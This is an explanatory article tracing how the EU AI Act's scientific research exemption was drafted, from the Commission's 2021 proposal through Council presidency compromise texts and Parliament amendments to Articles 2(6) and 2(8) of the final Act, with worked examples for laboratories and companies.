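# The scientific research exemption that the EU Council added to the AI Act

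## What did the Commission's 2021 proposal say about research?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on those who develop, sell or use AI systems, and these duties grow with the risk a system poses to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024. Its scientific research exemption, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models that are developed and put into service only for scientific research. *Recital 25* gives respect for the freedom of science as one reason for the exemption.

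The Commission's proposal had no general exemption for research. *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (European Commission, 2021), a press release of 21 April 2021, presented the proposal as the world's first legal framework on AI. The text exempted the military and certain foreign authorities, but only one sentence, in the preamble, dealt directly with research.

### How a proposal becomes EU law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws but cannot adopt them. Adoption requires the approval of both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the national governments sit. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the two are "on equal footing", according to the European Parliament briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Either can amend the Commission's text, which becomes law only when both approve the same version. Because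 the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. National parliaments don't rewrite its scope, so any gap in the wording applies across the EU.

Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency, chairing it for six months each. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021, France in the first half of 2022, and the Czech Republic after that. The job is largely drafting. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which is the Slovenian redraft of 29 November, opens by listing the presidency's work on the text, which included eight meetings of the Council's telecommunications working party between July and mid-November, six online workshops, and an informal meeting of ministers on the AI Act alone. On 12 October the presidency gave the governments two weeks to send written comments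 on the first 29 articles, and eighteen did. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) sets such comments beside the Commission's wording. The presidency drew on them for its redraft, but ran out of time and got little further than Article 7.

A redraft of this sort is called a Presidency compromise text. The redrafts continue until the ministers agree on a general approach, which is the Council's position for its talks with the Parliament. For the AI Act, they did so in December 2022. Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament then negotiate a common text, with the Commission present.

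### The risk tiers

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use, and its top category was a short list of banned practices. It banned AI that manipulated people through techniques they could not perceive, or that exploited the weaknesses of children or people with disabilities, where physical or psychological harm was likely. It also banned social scoring by public authorities and, with three exceptions, live biometric identification of people in public places for law enforcement.

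The next tier was high-risk systems, which developers could sell or use once the systems met a set of requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. A system also counted as high-risk if it served one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas, including education, hiring, credit, policing and border control. The requirements concerned the quality of the training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before release, the system also had to go through a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. For most Annex III systems, the developer carried out this assessment itself.

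A third set of rules required only transparency. People had to be told when they were dealing with a machine or when a system was reading their emotions, and anyone who made a deepfake had to label it. These duties could apply on top of the high-risk ones. The proposal placed no new obligations on all other AI, though the Commission hoped that its makers would adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the commentary that accompanied the proposal, stresses that whether a system is high-risk depends on its specific purpose as well as its function. This already kept a good deal of university research out of the high-risk category. For example, a program that ranks CVs is high-risk when a personnel department uses it. But if a doctoral student feeds invented CVs to the same kind of program to measure its bias, she isn't recruiting anyone, so on a natural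 reading her program falls outside Annex III.

### Who had duties, and from what moment

The proposal's definitions determined when its heavier rules began to apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defines a provider as a person or body that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and intends to place it on the market or put it into service under its own name. This includes public bodies and providers that charge nothing. A user is the person or body under whose authority the system runs. In a Commission example reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that buys the tool is a user.

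"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose, to a user or for the developer's own use.

The Commission deliberately took this vocabulary from product safety law. Recital 52, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, ties the rules to the EU's existing framework for marketing goods. Under that framework, a toy maker can build whatever prototypes it likes. The law applies only once a toy goes on sale, and it then covers how the maker designed and tested the toy.

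Applied to AI, the same logic left much laboratory work outside the rules. For example, a team might train a model on stored images, measure its accuracy on other stored images, publish the figures and archive the code. That team has not supplied the system to anyone, commercially or otherwise, or used it for any real-world task, so it has no provider duties and needs no exemption.

Some phrases in the proposal could worry a cautious university lawyer. Recital 1 refers to a uniform framework for the "development, marketing and use" of AI, and the memorandum describes requirements for the "design and development" of certain systems before they reach the market. I think most product lawyers would accept that the best reading of these passages is that they describe what a developer must be able to show on the day of release, so they create no duty for a developer who never releases anything.

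The words about own use were a problem because they meant a developer could put a system into service simply by starting to use it, without supplying it to anyone. A university that built a system and ran it in its own project might therefore be a provider, even if it had no customers. Other parts of the proposal support this reading. Recital 37 and Annex III made an exception for small-scale providers who put credit-scoring systems into service for their own use, which would have had little point unless own use normally counted. Recital 54 may also be relevant to universities, since many in Europe are public bodies. It let public authorities that put high-risk systems into service for their own use incorporate the quality-management rules into national or regional schemes.

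The definition covers own use "on the Union market", which arguably excludes a psychology laboratory because it is not on any market. But that reading would also seem to exclude a public authority that runs its own benefits software, which the Commission plainly meant to cover. The phrase "intended purpose" also makes it harder to exclude the laboratory. If a team builds a system to run a study, running the study seems to be its purpose, and the first session with participants seems to be its first use.

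The proposal also placed duties on users, regardless of who had built the system. Its definition of "user" excluded only people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so it covered scientists using AI systems at work.

Academic and research institutions submitted 152 of the 1,215 responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation. The Commission acknowledged in the memorandum that the proposal restricted the freedom of art and science, which Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. It defended the restrictions as proportionate and limited to the minimum necessary, but did not identify any area of research that the law would exempt.

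### Article 2 and recital 16

Article 2, which set the proposal's scope, was the natural place for a research exemption, but it did not mention research. Its first paragraph covered providers who place systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever they are based; users located in the EU; and providers and users abroad, if people in the EU use the system's output. The article excluded systems for exclusively military purposes, as well as foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. Almost none of the proposal applied directly to cars, aircraft and some other products with their own safety rules. The last paragraph left the liability rules for internet intermediaries unchanged.

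The proposal mentions research in recital 16, which explains the ban on manipulative systems. A recital is a numbered paragraph before the articles of an EU law; it gives reasons and guides interpretation but creates no obligation by itself. The last sentence of recital 16 states that the ban should not stifle research on such systems for legitimate purposes, provided that the research does not amount to using the system on people in a way that exposes them to harm, and that it follows recognised ethical standards for scientific research. The Council deleted this sentence in its later redrafting.

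The sentence seems to have been added late. Causse (2021), in *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021*, posted a draft that had leaked before publication, and the draft's recitals on manipulation do not mention research.

Research Professional News' *Ethical studies of artificial intelligence systems that “distort” human behaviour* reported the result as an exemption from the ban for some forms of research. That description is fair if "some" is read narrowly, because the sentence covers only one kind of banned system, and the recitals on social scoring and live biometric identification contain nothing similar. The sentence also addresses only the ban, not the high-risk requirements or the transparency obligations. Because it appears in a recital and the article containing the ban has no matching text, a researcher could cite it in court to help interpret the ban but could not rely on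 it as a right.

The proposal protected only a small part of research, so a reader could conclude that the rest of the proposal did apply to research, at least wherever a laboratory put a system into service or used one. If research had already been outside the law, the Commission would have had no need to protect that part.

The Commission specifically reassured researchers about the ban on manipulative systems, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that most of the high-risk rules covered research. The ban covered using a manipulative system as well as selling it, so it could apply to a laboratory that never released anything, which gave the Commission a particular reason to reassure researchers. Most of the high-risk duties fell on providers and applied only once a system reached the market or entered service. The inference still holds for the duties on users, because those also began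 with use. Only the labelling rule for deepfakes made an exception for the freedom of the arts and sciences.

### One study under the 2021 text

Suppose a university's psychology department builds a system that infers emotions from video of people's faces. The department will use it in a single study of its own and never share it.

The system counts as AI under the proposal, whose list of techniques included machine learning and even ordinary statistical approaches. A much simpler tool might also have qualified. While the team trains and tests the system on recordings, it has no obligations as a provider because it has not placed the system on the market or put it into service.

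When the first volunteer sits down in front of the camera, the university puts its system into service and becomes a provider, if "own use" is read widely. It is a user on either reading, because the system runs under its authority.

The system reads emotions but does not try to distort anyone's behaviour, so the ban on manipulation and recital 16 are irrelevant. It is not high-risk either, because Annex III listed emotion detection only when used by police or by migration and border authorities. The transparency duty still applies, because users of an emotion recognition system had to tell the people exposed to it that it was operating, and the proposal made no exception for research.

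Most studies could have met the notice requirement by adding a line to the consent form, but it would have been a real obstacle to studies that depend on participants not knowing, until the debriefing, that a machine was analysing their faces. Ethics committees sometimes approve such concealment, but the 2021 text gave them no power to waive the notice.

The obligations would have been much heavier if the same department had built a system to score admission tests and tried it on real applicants, because assessing people in admission tests was an Annex III use. As the provider, the university would have had to document the system, manage its risks, check its training data, carry out a conformity assessment and enter the system in an EU database before the first applicant sat the test. It could have argued that the system was not intended to assess anybody because the trial scores had no effect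 on admissions, but that argument would have failed if even one admission depended on a score.

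## Why did the Council add a research exemption, and what did it say?

In October 2021 at least nine governments raised research in their written comments on the Commission's proposal, and most of them wanted the law not to cover it. Some believed that the proposal already excluded research and only wanted this stated explicitly. Others were unsure whether it did, or worried about Europe's competitiveness. The Slovenian presidency responded in November by adding two paragraphs to Article 2 and a new recital, 12a. The French presidency kept all three, word for word, in its consolidated text of June 2022.

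### What the governments asked for

The comments appear in the Council of the European Union's table of submissions from seventeen governments. The Council released the table in January 2022 with some passages removed, so other governments may also have mentioned research.

Czechia proposed the broadest wording, a single sentence under which the regulation would not apply to research activities in relation to AI. It also wanted the presidency to delete the sentence in recital 16 that protected some research on manipulative systems. Czechia reasoned that once Article 2 excluded all research, a recital protecting one kind would only cause confusion.

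Belgium made the same two requests. Its draft sentence matches the Czech one, including the misspelling "activites", except for the added word "also". The two governments also made an identical remark about non-EU countries elsewhere in Article 2, so they probably worked together, and their comments are weak evidence that they read the proposal the same way independently. In its submission, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 3 November, Belgium stated more confidently than the Czech government that research activities "are not in the scope of the regulation" and asked the presidency to make this explicit.

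Sweden modelled a general rule on the sentence in recital 16. Its draft would exclude research on any AI system from the regulation, provided that the research had a legitimate purpose and followed recognised ethical standards. Sweden left out the recital's other condition, which concerned exposing people to harm. It argued that ethics rules for research already existed, and that without an exclusion Europe risked losing innovation, competitiveness and perhaps some security. It also wanted scientists to be free to study systems that no one wants to use. Sweden asked how the proposed regulation related to existing ethical review, and doubted that it was compatible with Swedish law when a university develops an AI system.

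Spain's draft exemption covered developing AI systems and putting them into service for research and development, as long as they were not about to go on the market. It also covered publishing open-source AI that isn't meant for operational use, such as experimental code in a public repository. Like Belgium, Spain seems to have thought that research was already outside the law, since it wrote that more clarity would be welcome "even if R&D was not included".

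Portugal was worried about the same repositories. Researchers regularly upload models to them, and Portugal feared that the law might regulate the uploaders, or the companies that run the repositories, even if they had placed nothing on the market. It recommended that the definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service" exclude the use of AI for internal research and development. This remedy doesn't quite fit the problem, because a model that anyone can download is no longer internal.

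Poland wanted Article 1 to exclude systems developed purely for science. Failing that, it would accept a recital confirming that research on systems that would never be traded did not have to meet the requirements. It added that the bans and transparency duties might be meant to apply always, even to science, and that the text should make this clear if so. Slovakia asked for Article 2 to say plainly that research and development was excluded, to the extent that the Commission did not intend to regulate it, and warned that many AI systems keep changing as their makers develop them. Finland, in preliminary comments, asked the presidency to clarify how the regulation related to scientific research.

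Malta commented that people should be able to explore any technology, even a banned one, but only in a controlled environment such as a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI. Developers would have to document why the work was needed and what they hoped to learn, and a panel of experts could refuse permission.

The heading of a second table, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), lists comments from Hungary, Ireland and France, but the released text contains none from Hungary. Ireland complained that the definition of AI was broad enough to hamper innovation, and France asked for changes on data retention and conformity assessment, but neither mentioned scientific research. The Council removed several passages from this table too, including some on the definition of AI, so this is only weak evidence that the three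 governments had no view on the subject.

### Article 2(6): systems built for science

The Council of the European Union's compromise text of 29 November contains a scientific research exemption, which excludes AI systems from the AI Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which they were built and "put into service".

The exemption applies to AI systems built only for science, including those built by a company's laboratory. A university's systems are not exempt just because a university built them. No part of the regulation applies to an exempt system, so neither its users nor its providers have duties under it.

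The words "put into service" matter most because, under the Commission's proposal, a laboratory that ran its own system in a study had arguably put it into service. Article 2(6) exempts the system even if the laboratory has done so. The AI Act would no longer require the psychology department that builds an emotion-reading system for a single study to tell its volunteers about the system, though an ethics committee might still insist. The admissions test qualifies for the exemption if the department only studies the scores, but not if the university also uses them to admit students, because science is then no longer the sole purpose.

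The paragraph also excludes the "output" of such systems. The presidency did not explain why, but the likely reason is that Article 2 also applied the law to providers and users abroad if their systems' output was used in the EU. Without that word, the law might have covered a laboratory in Boston just because it shared an AI system's predictions with colleagues in Vienna.

### Article 2(7): work before release

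Article 2(7) exempts any research and development activity on AI systems, so long as the work "does not lead to or entail" placing a system on the market or putting it into service. The paragraph does not use the word "scientific", so it also covers a company developing a product. It is the forerunner of the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8) of the final Act.

If a company spends two years training a program to rank job applicants and then abandons it, Article 2(7) exempts all of that work. If the company sells the program instead, the work has led to a product, and the exemption no longer applies. The more natural reading, as in product safety law, is that the company's duties begin at release, since it can't sensibly have been breaking the law for the two years before the sale. The phrase "lead to" is still awkward, because a team often can't know at the start whether its work will end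 in a product.

### Recital 12a: the reasons and the limits

Recital 12a gives two reasons for the new paragraphs: the regulation should not undermine research and development, and it should respect the freedom of science. In their released comments on research, the governments argued for legal certainty, innovation and competitiveness, but did not mention the freedom of science. The presidency may have taken the second reason from discussions in the working party, or from the Commission, which had already conceded that the proposal restricted this freedom.

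The recital then limits the exemption. The regulation still applies to product-oriented research, meaning research by providers that is meant to lead to a product, insofar as that research leads to or involves a release. It also applies to any other AI system used in research. For example, a commercial image classifier is still covered when a biologist uses it in an experiment, because its maker did not develop it specifically for science.

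The last sentence of the recital calls for all research and development to follow recognised ethical standards for scientific research "under all circumstances". Sweden's version had put this requirement in the article and made it a condition of the exemption, so a project that broke the standards would have come under the AI Act. Because the requirement appears only in the recital, a breach does not cancel the exemption.

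The presidency's choice has some merit. Under Sweden's version, the authorities that enforce the AI Act would have had to judge research ethics, which ethics committees already do under national rules. The drawback is that the AI Act offers no remedy of its own where those rules are weak or missing.

The presidency also deleted the research sentence from recital 16, as Czechia and Belgium had asked. It moved the ethical standards to recital 12a but dropped the condition about exposing people to harm. Because the bans are part of the regulation, they do not apply to a system that meets the terms of Article 2(6). A laboratory could build a manipulative system purely for a study and try it on volunteers without breaching the AI Act's ban, even if the study harmed them. The harm would be a matter for other laws and the ethics committee. Poland had asked whether the bans always apply, and the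 new text implies that they do not, though the presidency did not say so explicitly.

### Which requests the presidency met

The presidency made the deletion that Czechia and Belgium wanted, but its exclusion was narrower than their sentence about all "research activities". It also added the explicit statement that Poland, Slovakia and Finland wanted, putting it in both an article and a recital, though Poland would have accepted either. It did not take up Slovakia's warning about systems that keep changing or Malta's suggestion to make research depend on a sandbox.

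Spain's proposal is the closest in structure to the final wording, because both mention development and putting into service. The presidency adopted Spain's point about research but not its point about open source, and nothing in Article 2 protected a researcher who uploads a model for others to use. The November text also added Article 52a, under which releasing a general purpose AI system would not by itself trigger any requirements. These are systems that perform broadly useful functions, such as image recognition or translation. The article helped some of the uploaders Portugal had mentioned, but not those who uploaded specialised models, such as those that score loan applicants.

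### A summary broader than the law

The presidency described the exemption more loosely than it drafted it. According to the cover note, the law does not cover any system or output "used for the sole purpose of research and development". The presidency described the exemption the same way in the Council's progress report of 22 November, written for national ambassadors and ministers.

According to the summary, the exemption depends only on how someone uses a system, while under Article 2(6) it also depends on why someone built it. If a sociologist buys a commercial CV-screening program and uses it only to measure its bias, the program is exempt according to the summary but not under Article 2(6), because its maker developed it for recruiters. She can't rely on the exemption, though she may have few duties in practice, since the maker carries most of them and she isn't recruiting anyone.

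The summary also omits the word "scientific". A company that privately tests a prototype for targeting advertisements is doing research and development, but it would have trouble calling the work scientific. It would have to rely on the exemption in Article 2(7), which ends once the company puts the prototype into service. A minister who read only the progress report could easily have concluded that all research use of AI was now exempt.

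### Was it a clarification or a change?

The presidency wrote that it had "clarified" the law's position on research. If the exemption was only a clarification, the Commission's proposal had never covered research.

Belgium and Spain read the proposal that way. So did Czechia, more or less, since it asked for a clear statement that research activities "are not covered". The proposal's structure partly supports this reading, because most of its duties began only when a provider released a system or put it into service. Article 2(7) adds little to that limit. The presidency also changed the definition of a provider to match. The Commission had included anyone who develops a system "with a view to" releasing it, whereas the November text requires the developer to have placed it on the market or put it into service.

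Writing an existing exclusion into the law can still be worthwhile, as the parallel debate about national security showed. France commented that the Commission considered national security to be outside the regulation by nature, but that several institutions feared the EU's Court of Justice might decide otherwise unless the text explicitly excluded it. Sweden made the same point, citing recent judgments of the Court.

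The word "clarified" proves little, however, because the presidency used it freely. In the same cover note, the presidency "clarified" that other bodies could run live biometric identification on behalf of the police, which seems to be a substantive change. In a single sentence, it also described the national security exclusion as both part of a clarification and the "main change" to the scope.

Article 2(6) was probably more than a clarification, because on a natural reading the proposal's rules on own use and on users already applied to laboratories. Finland and Poland could not tell from the proposal whether it covered research, and Sweden expected it to cause problems for its universities. The Council wrote in Recital 12a that it was "necessary to exclude" scientific systems from the regulation's scope, which suggests that they would otherwise have been covered.

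Another edit in the same text strengthens this view. The Commission's definition of "putting into service" had covered own use "on the Union market", so laboratories could argue that they fell outside it. The presidency changed this to "in the Union". Without Article 2(6), the November text would therefore have covered a laboratory's own systems more clearly than the Commission's proposal did.

The label therefore fits Article 2(6) better than Article 2(7). Article 2(6) narrowed the law's scope by exempting systems that laboratories use on people from the transparency duties, the high-risk requirements and even the bans. Article 2(7) mostly restated when the duties began.

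### What the French presidency did with the text

Under the French presidency, the working party examined the Slovenian draft in detail on 11 January 2022. France then wrote compromise versions of the parts Slovenia had not reached. On 15 June, France combined everything in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), for discussion two days later.

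The cover note lists 24 main changes to the recitals and five to the articles, but none concerns Article 2(6), Article 2(7) or recital 12a. Statewatch's *EU*, a news item from June 2022, passed on the list of article changes in English, so its readers would not have learned about the draft's research exemption from that list.

The wording shows that France left the exemption unchanged. Both paragraphs of Article 2 are identical to the Slovenian ones, and so is recital 12a, down to the misspelling "reaserch". The list alone doesn't show this, since the underlining in the document marks changes only from France's own earlier drafts.

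France put square brackets around the word "exclusively" in the neighbouring exclusion for military and national security systems, which usually means that a point in a draft is still open. It did not bracket "sole purpose" in the research exemption. France also added recital 5a, which describes the regulation as covering systems to be placed on the market and put into service in the EU. This supports the view that the law is about products, but it is little help to a laboratory that puts its own system into service.

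The French text was less favorable to researchers who publish general models than the Slovenian one. France reworked the recital on general purpose AI and moved it to 12aa, which calls for "proportionate and tailored requirements" for such systems before their release. The definition of these systems expressly includes open-source software.

### Testing on real people

France's main contribution for developers was rules on testing AI systems in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Article 54a let providers test the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or education, before releasing them and without joining a regulatory sandbox. According to Recital 72a, the aim was to speed up the development of these systems and their arrival on the market.

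The tests came with about a dozen conditions. The provider had to send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which had 30 days to object, and register the test in an EU database. A test could last only as long as necessary, up to twelve months. Qualified people had to oversee it, and it had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.

Article 54b required every participant to learn about the nature and aims of the test and give informed consent before taking part. Participants could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider had to report serious incidents and was liable for damage under existing law. The article left in place any ethical review that national or EU law required.

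The French definition of putting into service has a matching exception for field testing, so such a trial would not count as the system's first use. The exception cites Article 64a, which looks like a mistake for Article 54a.

These rules contrast sharply with Article 2(6). Suppose a company wants to sell universities a program that scores admission tests, and first tries it on real applicants. The company needs a plan, a registration and the consent of every applicant. If a university department builds a similar program and runs the same trial purely to study how such scoring works, the AI Act requires none of these things. The applicants face much the same risks in both trials, but the department's duties towards them come from research ethics and other laws, such as data protection law.

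## How did the exemption change before it became law?

The Czech presidency widened the exemption in 2022, the European Parliament proposed limits to it in 2023, and the final text combines their work. The biggest change affected companies. The Slovenian draft of November 2021 applied the law to product-oriented research insofar as it led to a release, but the final Act does not apply to such research until the release.

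### Early objections

Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, called the exemption broad and worried about the people on whom researchers test AI. They argued that research on systems such as those that read emotions, or those that use biometric data to categorize people on pseudoscientific grounds, could seriously affect people's rights, especially if a project ignored minimum legal and ethical standards. As an alternative to the exemption, they suggested giving researchers easier access to regulatory sandboxes, where the rules could be suspended more safely.

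They quoted the presidency's loose summary, so the exemption looked broader to them than it was. The stakes in their examples were also fairly low because, as they noted, the draft placed only transparency duties on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. A volunteer in an exempt study would mostly have lost the right to be notified.

In *Proposed EU AI Act*, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) welcomed the exemption, which they had called for earlier. They thought the Commission's proposal was ambiguous about research and likely to burden universities and small firms. But they warned that a dishonest developer could present product work as research. They read the sole-purpose condition and the limit on work that leads to a product as signs that the presidency had seen this risk. They doubted that authorities could easily enforce either, because it is hard to establish that science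 is a developer's only purpose or to ensure that an exempt system never reaches the market. They called this concern "not too critical".

The first difficulty seems more serious than the second. A sale is visible, and it brings the system under the law whatever the developer said before. A false claim about purpose is much harder to detect if the developer only runs the system in-house.

Kazim and colleagues also wanted a similar exemption for small and medium-sized firms, with a monetary threshold that would cover most start-ups, because small firms play a large part in research and innovation. Unlike the research exemption, this one would have depended on the size of the firm and could have covered finished products. A start-up with five employees can sell a program that screens thousands of job applicants, and a mistake in it harms them as much as one in a large company's program.

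The Guild, an association of 21 research-intensive universities, had the opposite worry to Malgieri and Tiani. Its *Proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from December 2021, responded to the Commission's proposal, not the Council's draft. The Guild accepted that the Commission did not intend to create obligations for research, but worried that the law might still prohibit some projects or force researchers to prove that their work complied.

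The Guild's main example was grant applications. Researchers who seek EU funding for work with AI already have to describe the ethical risks and, if they foresee any, assess their own project. The Guild feared funders would also demand proof that every AI system in a project complied with the AI Act. It suggested requiring ethical approval only for projects with specific risky systems. It was also concerned that the definition of AI covered ordinary statistical methods. Another concern was that countries would interpret the law differently, as they had with the EU's data protection regulation, to the detriment of health research.

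The Guild wanted the Commission to extend the research sentence in recital 16 to the other banned systems, and to put it in the articles. On the bans, this was less than the Council had just offered, because the Council's Article 2(6) exempted purely scientific systems from all of them, without that sentence's conditions on harm and ethics.

### The Czech drafts

The Czech presidency began in July 2022. Its first redraft, known as the second compromise text, kept the wording of the research provisions and only renumbered recital 12a as 12ab. Governments had until 2 September to comment.

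Germany asked for one change to these provisions, in comments that the Council of the European Union circulated on 19 September. It wanted to add the words "within the scope of this regulation" to the condition in Article 2(7) that research must not "lead to or entail" a release. It found the draft unclear on whether the law excluded the development of AI for national security. With the extra words, a laboratory developing a surveillance system for an intelligence service would have kept its exemption, because the law did not cover the system's eventual use.

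Germany did not comment on Article 2(6), but two of its other questions are relevant to it. It asked whether the words "own use", which were why laboratories needed an exemption, gave the AI Act a different scope from the EU's medical device rules. It also pointed out that the draft made the status of general purpose systems depend on the provider's intention without settling who judges that intention or when. The sole-purpose condition has the same problem. Italy's comments, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), do not address the research provisions.

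The Council of the European Union circulated the fourth compromise text on 19 October. By then the presidency had deleted the condition that Germany wanted to adjust. Under the new Article 2(7), the regulation did not apply to "any research and development activity regarding AI systems".

The presidency also rewrote the recital, now numbered 12b, so that the law did not apply to product-oriented research by providers. A company still had to comply once it released a system that came out of the research. The rules on sandboxes and testing in real-world conditions still applied.

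The Council had therefore changed its position on product research well before the Parliament adopted one. The presidency didn't explain why. Its cover note lists the recital among "minor clarifications and corrections" and doesn't mention Article 2(7). The note covers only changes since the third draft, so the presidency had probably rewritten the article by September. The third draft reached the Austrian parliament on 16 September, and the working party discussed it on 22 and 29 September, according to a later Council note.

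Calling the change "minor" is defensible if the law had never applied to research before release. But the old wording left room for doubt, and a company's lawyers would have noticed the change.

The new Article 2(7) closely resembles a sentence that Czechia had proposed a year earlier, before it held the Council presidency. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a presidency is supposed to broker agreement and needs the other governments' support. The ministers accepted the wording as part of the Council's general approach on 6 December 2022.

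The draft article set no time limit and did not mention real-world testing. Both limits appeared only in the recital, which was not binding. A company that tried out a hiring program on real applicants could therefore have argued that this was exempt research and development, even though the same draft set detailed conditions for such trials.

### What the Parliament proposed

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It proposed an exemption for research, testing and development on an AI system before its release, with several limits:

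- The work had to respect fundamental rights and the applicable EU law.
- The exemption did not cover testing in real-world conditions.
- The Commission could adopt more detailed rules to prevent abuse of the exemption.
- A new EU body, the AI Office, would issue guidance on research and development, partly so that national authorities applied the exemption in the same way.

The first limit was a condition of the exemption, so a company that trained a face-analysis program on illegally collected photographs, for example, would have lost the exemption and also faced penalties under data protection law. It's unclear how much losing the exemption would have mattered, since most of the company's duties under the AI Act would still have begun only when it released the program.

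The Parliament's amendments to Article 2 had no equivalent of the Council's Article 2(6). One of the Parliament's recitals supported excluding systems developed only for scientific research, but its version of Article 2 exempted only work done before a system was released or put into service. A university that ran its own emotion-reading system in a study would arguably have put it into service and so lost the exemption.

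The Parliament paid more attention than the Council to researchers who publish their code. It proposed a separate exemption for open-source AI components, unless a provider released them as part of a system that was high-risk or subject to the bans or transparency duties. The Parliament's recital 12a is about what openly shared software and data contribute to research, so it could not replace an exemption for laboratories. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, a table comparing the institutions' texts, pairs it with the Council's research recital because both refer to research.

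### The negotiated text

Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and an EU Council draft dated 21 January 2024 sets out the agreed text. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. The table compares the research provisions with those of the Slovenian draft.

| Subject | Draft of November 2021 | Final Act | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built for science | Article 2(6) exempts AI systems, and their output, developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and AI models on the same terms | Negotiators added models to the Council's paragraph |
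| Work before release | Article 2(7) exempts research and development that does not "lead to or entail" a release | Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development before release | Mainly the Parliament |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Article 2 does not mention it | Article 2(8) does not exempt it | The Parliament |
| Other EU law | Article 2 does not mention it in connection with research | Work under Article 2(8) must follow applicable EU law | The Parliament, in a weaker form |
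| Product-oriented research | Recital 12a applies the law insofar as the research leads to or entails a release | Recital 25 does not apply the law before release | The Czech presidency |

The Council wrote Article 2(6), and its wording hardly changed in three years. The addition of "AI models" matters because the final Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots. A model is the trained core of an AI system, to which a developer adds an interface and other software. Without the addition, a laboratory's AI system could have been exempt while the model inside it was not.

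Article 2(8) is closer to the Parliament's text, but the negotiators weakened its protection of fundamental rights by referring only to applicable EU law. That law includes the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is addressed mainly to EU institutions and national governments. The Parliament's explicit wording would therefore have been clearer for a private laboratory.

The negotiators also put the reference to EU law in its own sentence, whereas the Parliament had made compliance with EU law a condition of the exemption. On the more natural reading, a company that breaks data protection law during its research is liable for that breach but keeps its exemption from the AI Act. The 2021 draft had treated research ethics in much the same way.

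The Commission's power to adopt rules against abuse disappeared from the exemption, as did the provision for AI Office guidance on it.

*Recital 25* mostly follows the Council's recital of October 2022, including its treatment of product-oriented research. The negotiators added that research should follow applicable EU law and, echoing the Parliament's recital, that the regulation should support innovation. They kept the rule that any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act.

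### When research becomes a product

Suppose a company spends two years developing a program that ranks job applicants, tests it for a few months and then sells it. Under the 2021 draft, a strict authority could have argued that the law had covered the research from the start, because the research had led to a product.

The final Act imposes no duties on the company while it trains the program on old applications and compares different designs, and none afterwards if it abandons the project. The company must still follow other laws, such as data protection law if the applications contain personal data.

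If the company tests the program on real job applicants, however, Article 2(8) does not exempt the testing. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company has to follow Article 60. That article keeps the main conditions of the French presidency's rules on such trials, including a testing plan, registration and, as a rule, informed consent. The trial can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six.

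When the company sells the program, it has to meet all the requirements for a high-risk system, including some that concern the exempt years. The technical documentation must describe how the company developed the program, why it made its main design choices and where the training data came from. A company that kept no records during the research may be unable to reconstruct these details. A company that hopes to sell a high-risk system therefore has good reason to keep records from the start, even though the Act doesn't apply yet.

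### Which objections did the changes answer?

The changes gave companies less reason to disguise product work as science. In 2021 a company might have wanted to call its research scientific because product-oriented research had weaker protection. Now both are exempt before release, so the label makes little difference at that stage. It still matters once a developer starts using a system, because Article 2(6), unlike Article 2(8), can exempt a system in service. An authority would then have to work out how to tell whether science is really the only purpose, a question Kazim and colleagues raised, without the rules and guidance that the Parliament proposed.

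Malgieri and Tiani got part of what they wanted. Article 2(8) now limits real-world testing and makes clear that companies need safeguards when they test unfinished high-risk products on the public. But Article 2(6) has no matching limit, and the Act does not require purely scientific projects to join a sandbox.

Their objection also matters more now than it did in 2021, because the rest of the Act has become stricter. The final Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as a person's race or political opinions. A system that qualifies under Article 2(6) is exempt from all of these rules, whereas in 2021 the main rule it would have avoided was a duty to inform people.

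The final Act's articles include a broader research exemption than The Guild had asked for. The Act also defines AI more narrowly than the Commission's proposal did and no longer lists statistical approaches as such, which should reassure researchers who use ordinary statistics. But funders can still ask applicants about the Act, so grant conditions could create the paperwork The Guild feared. National authorities could also interpret "sole purpose" differently.

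The final Act gave small firms simpler documentation, lower maximum fines and priority access to sandboxes, normally free of charge, but not the general exemption that Kazim and colleagues proposed. Start-ups can do research before release on the same terms as large companies, and they must meet the same basic safety requirements if they sell a high-risk system.

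## What does the final exemption cover, and where is its limit disputed?

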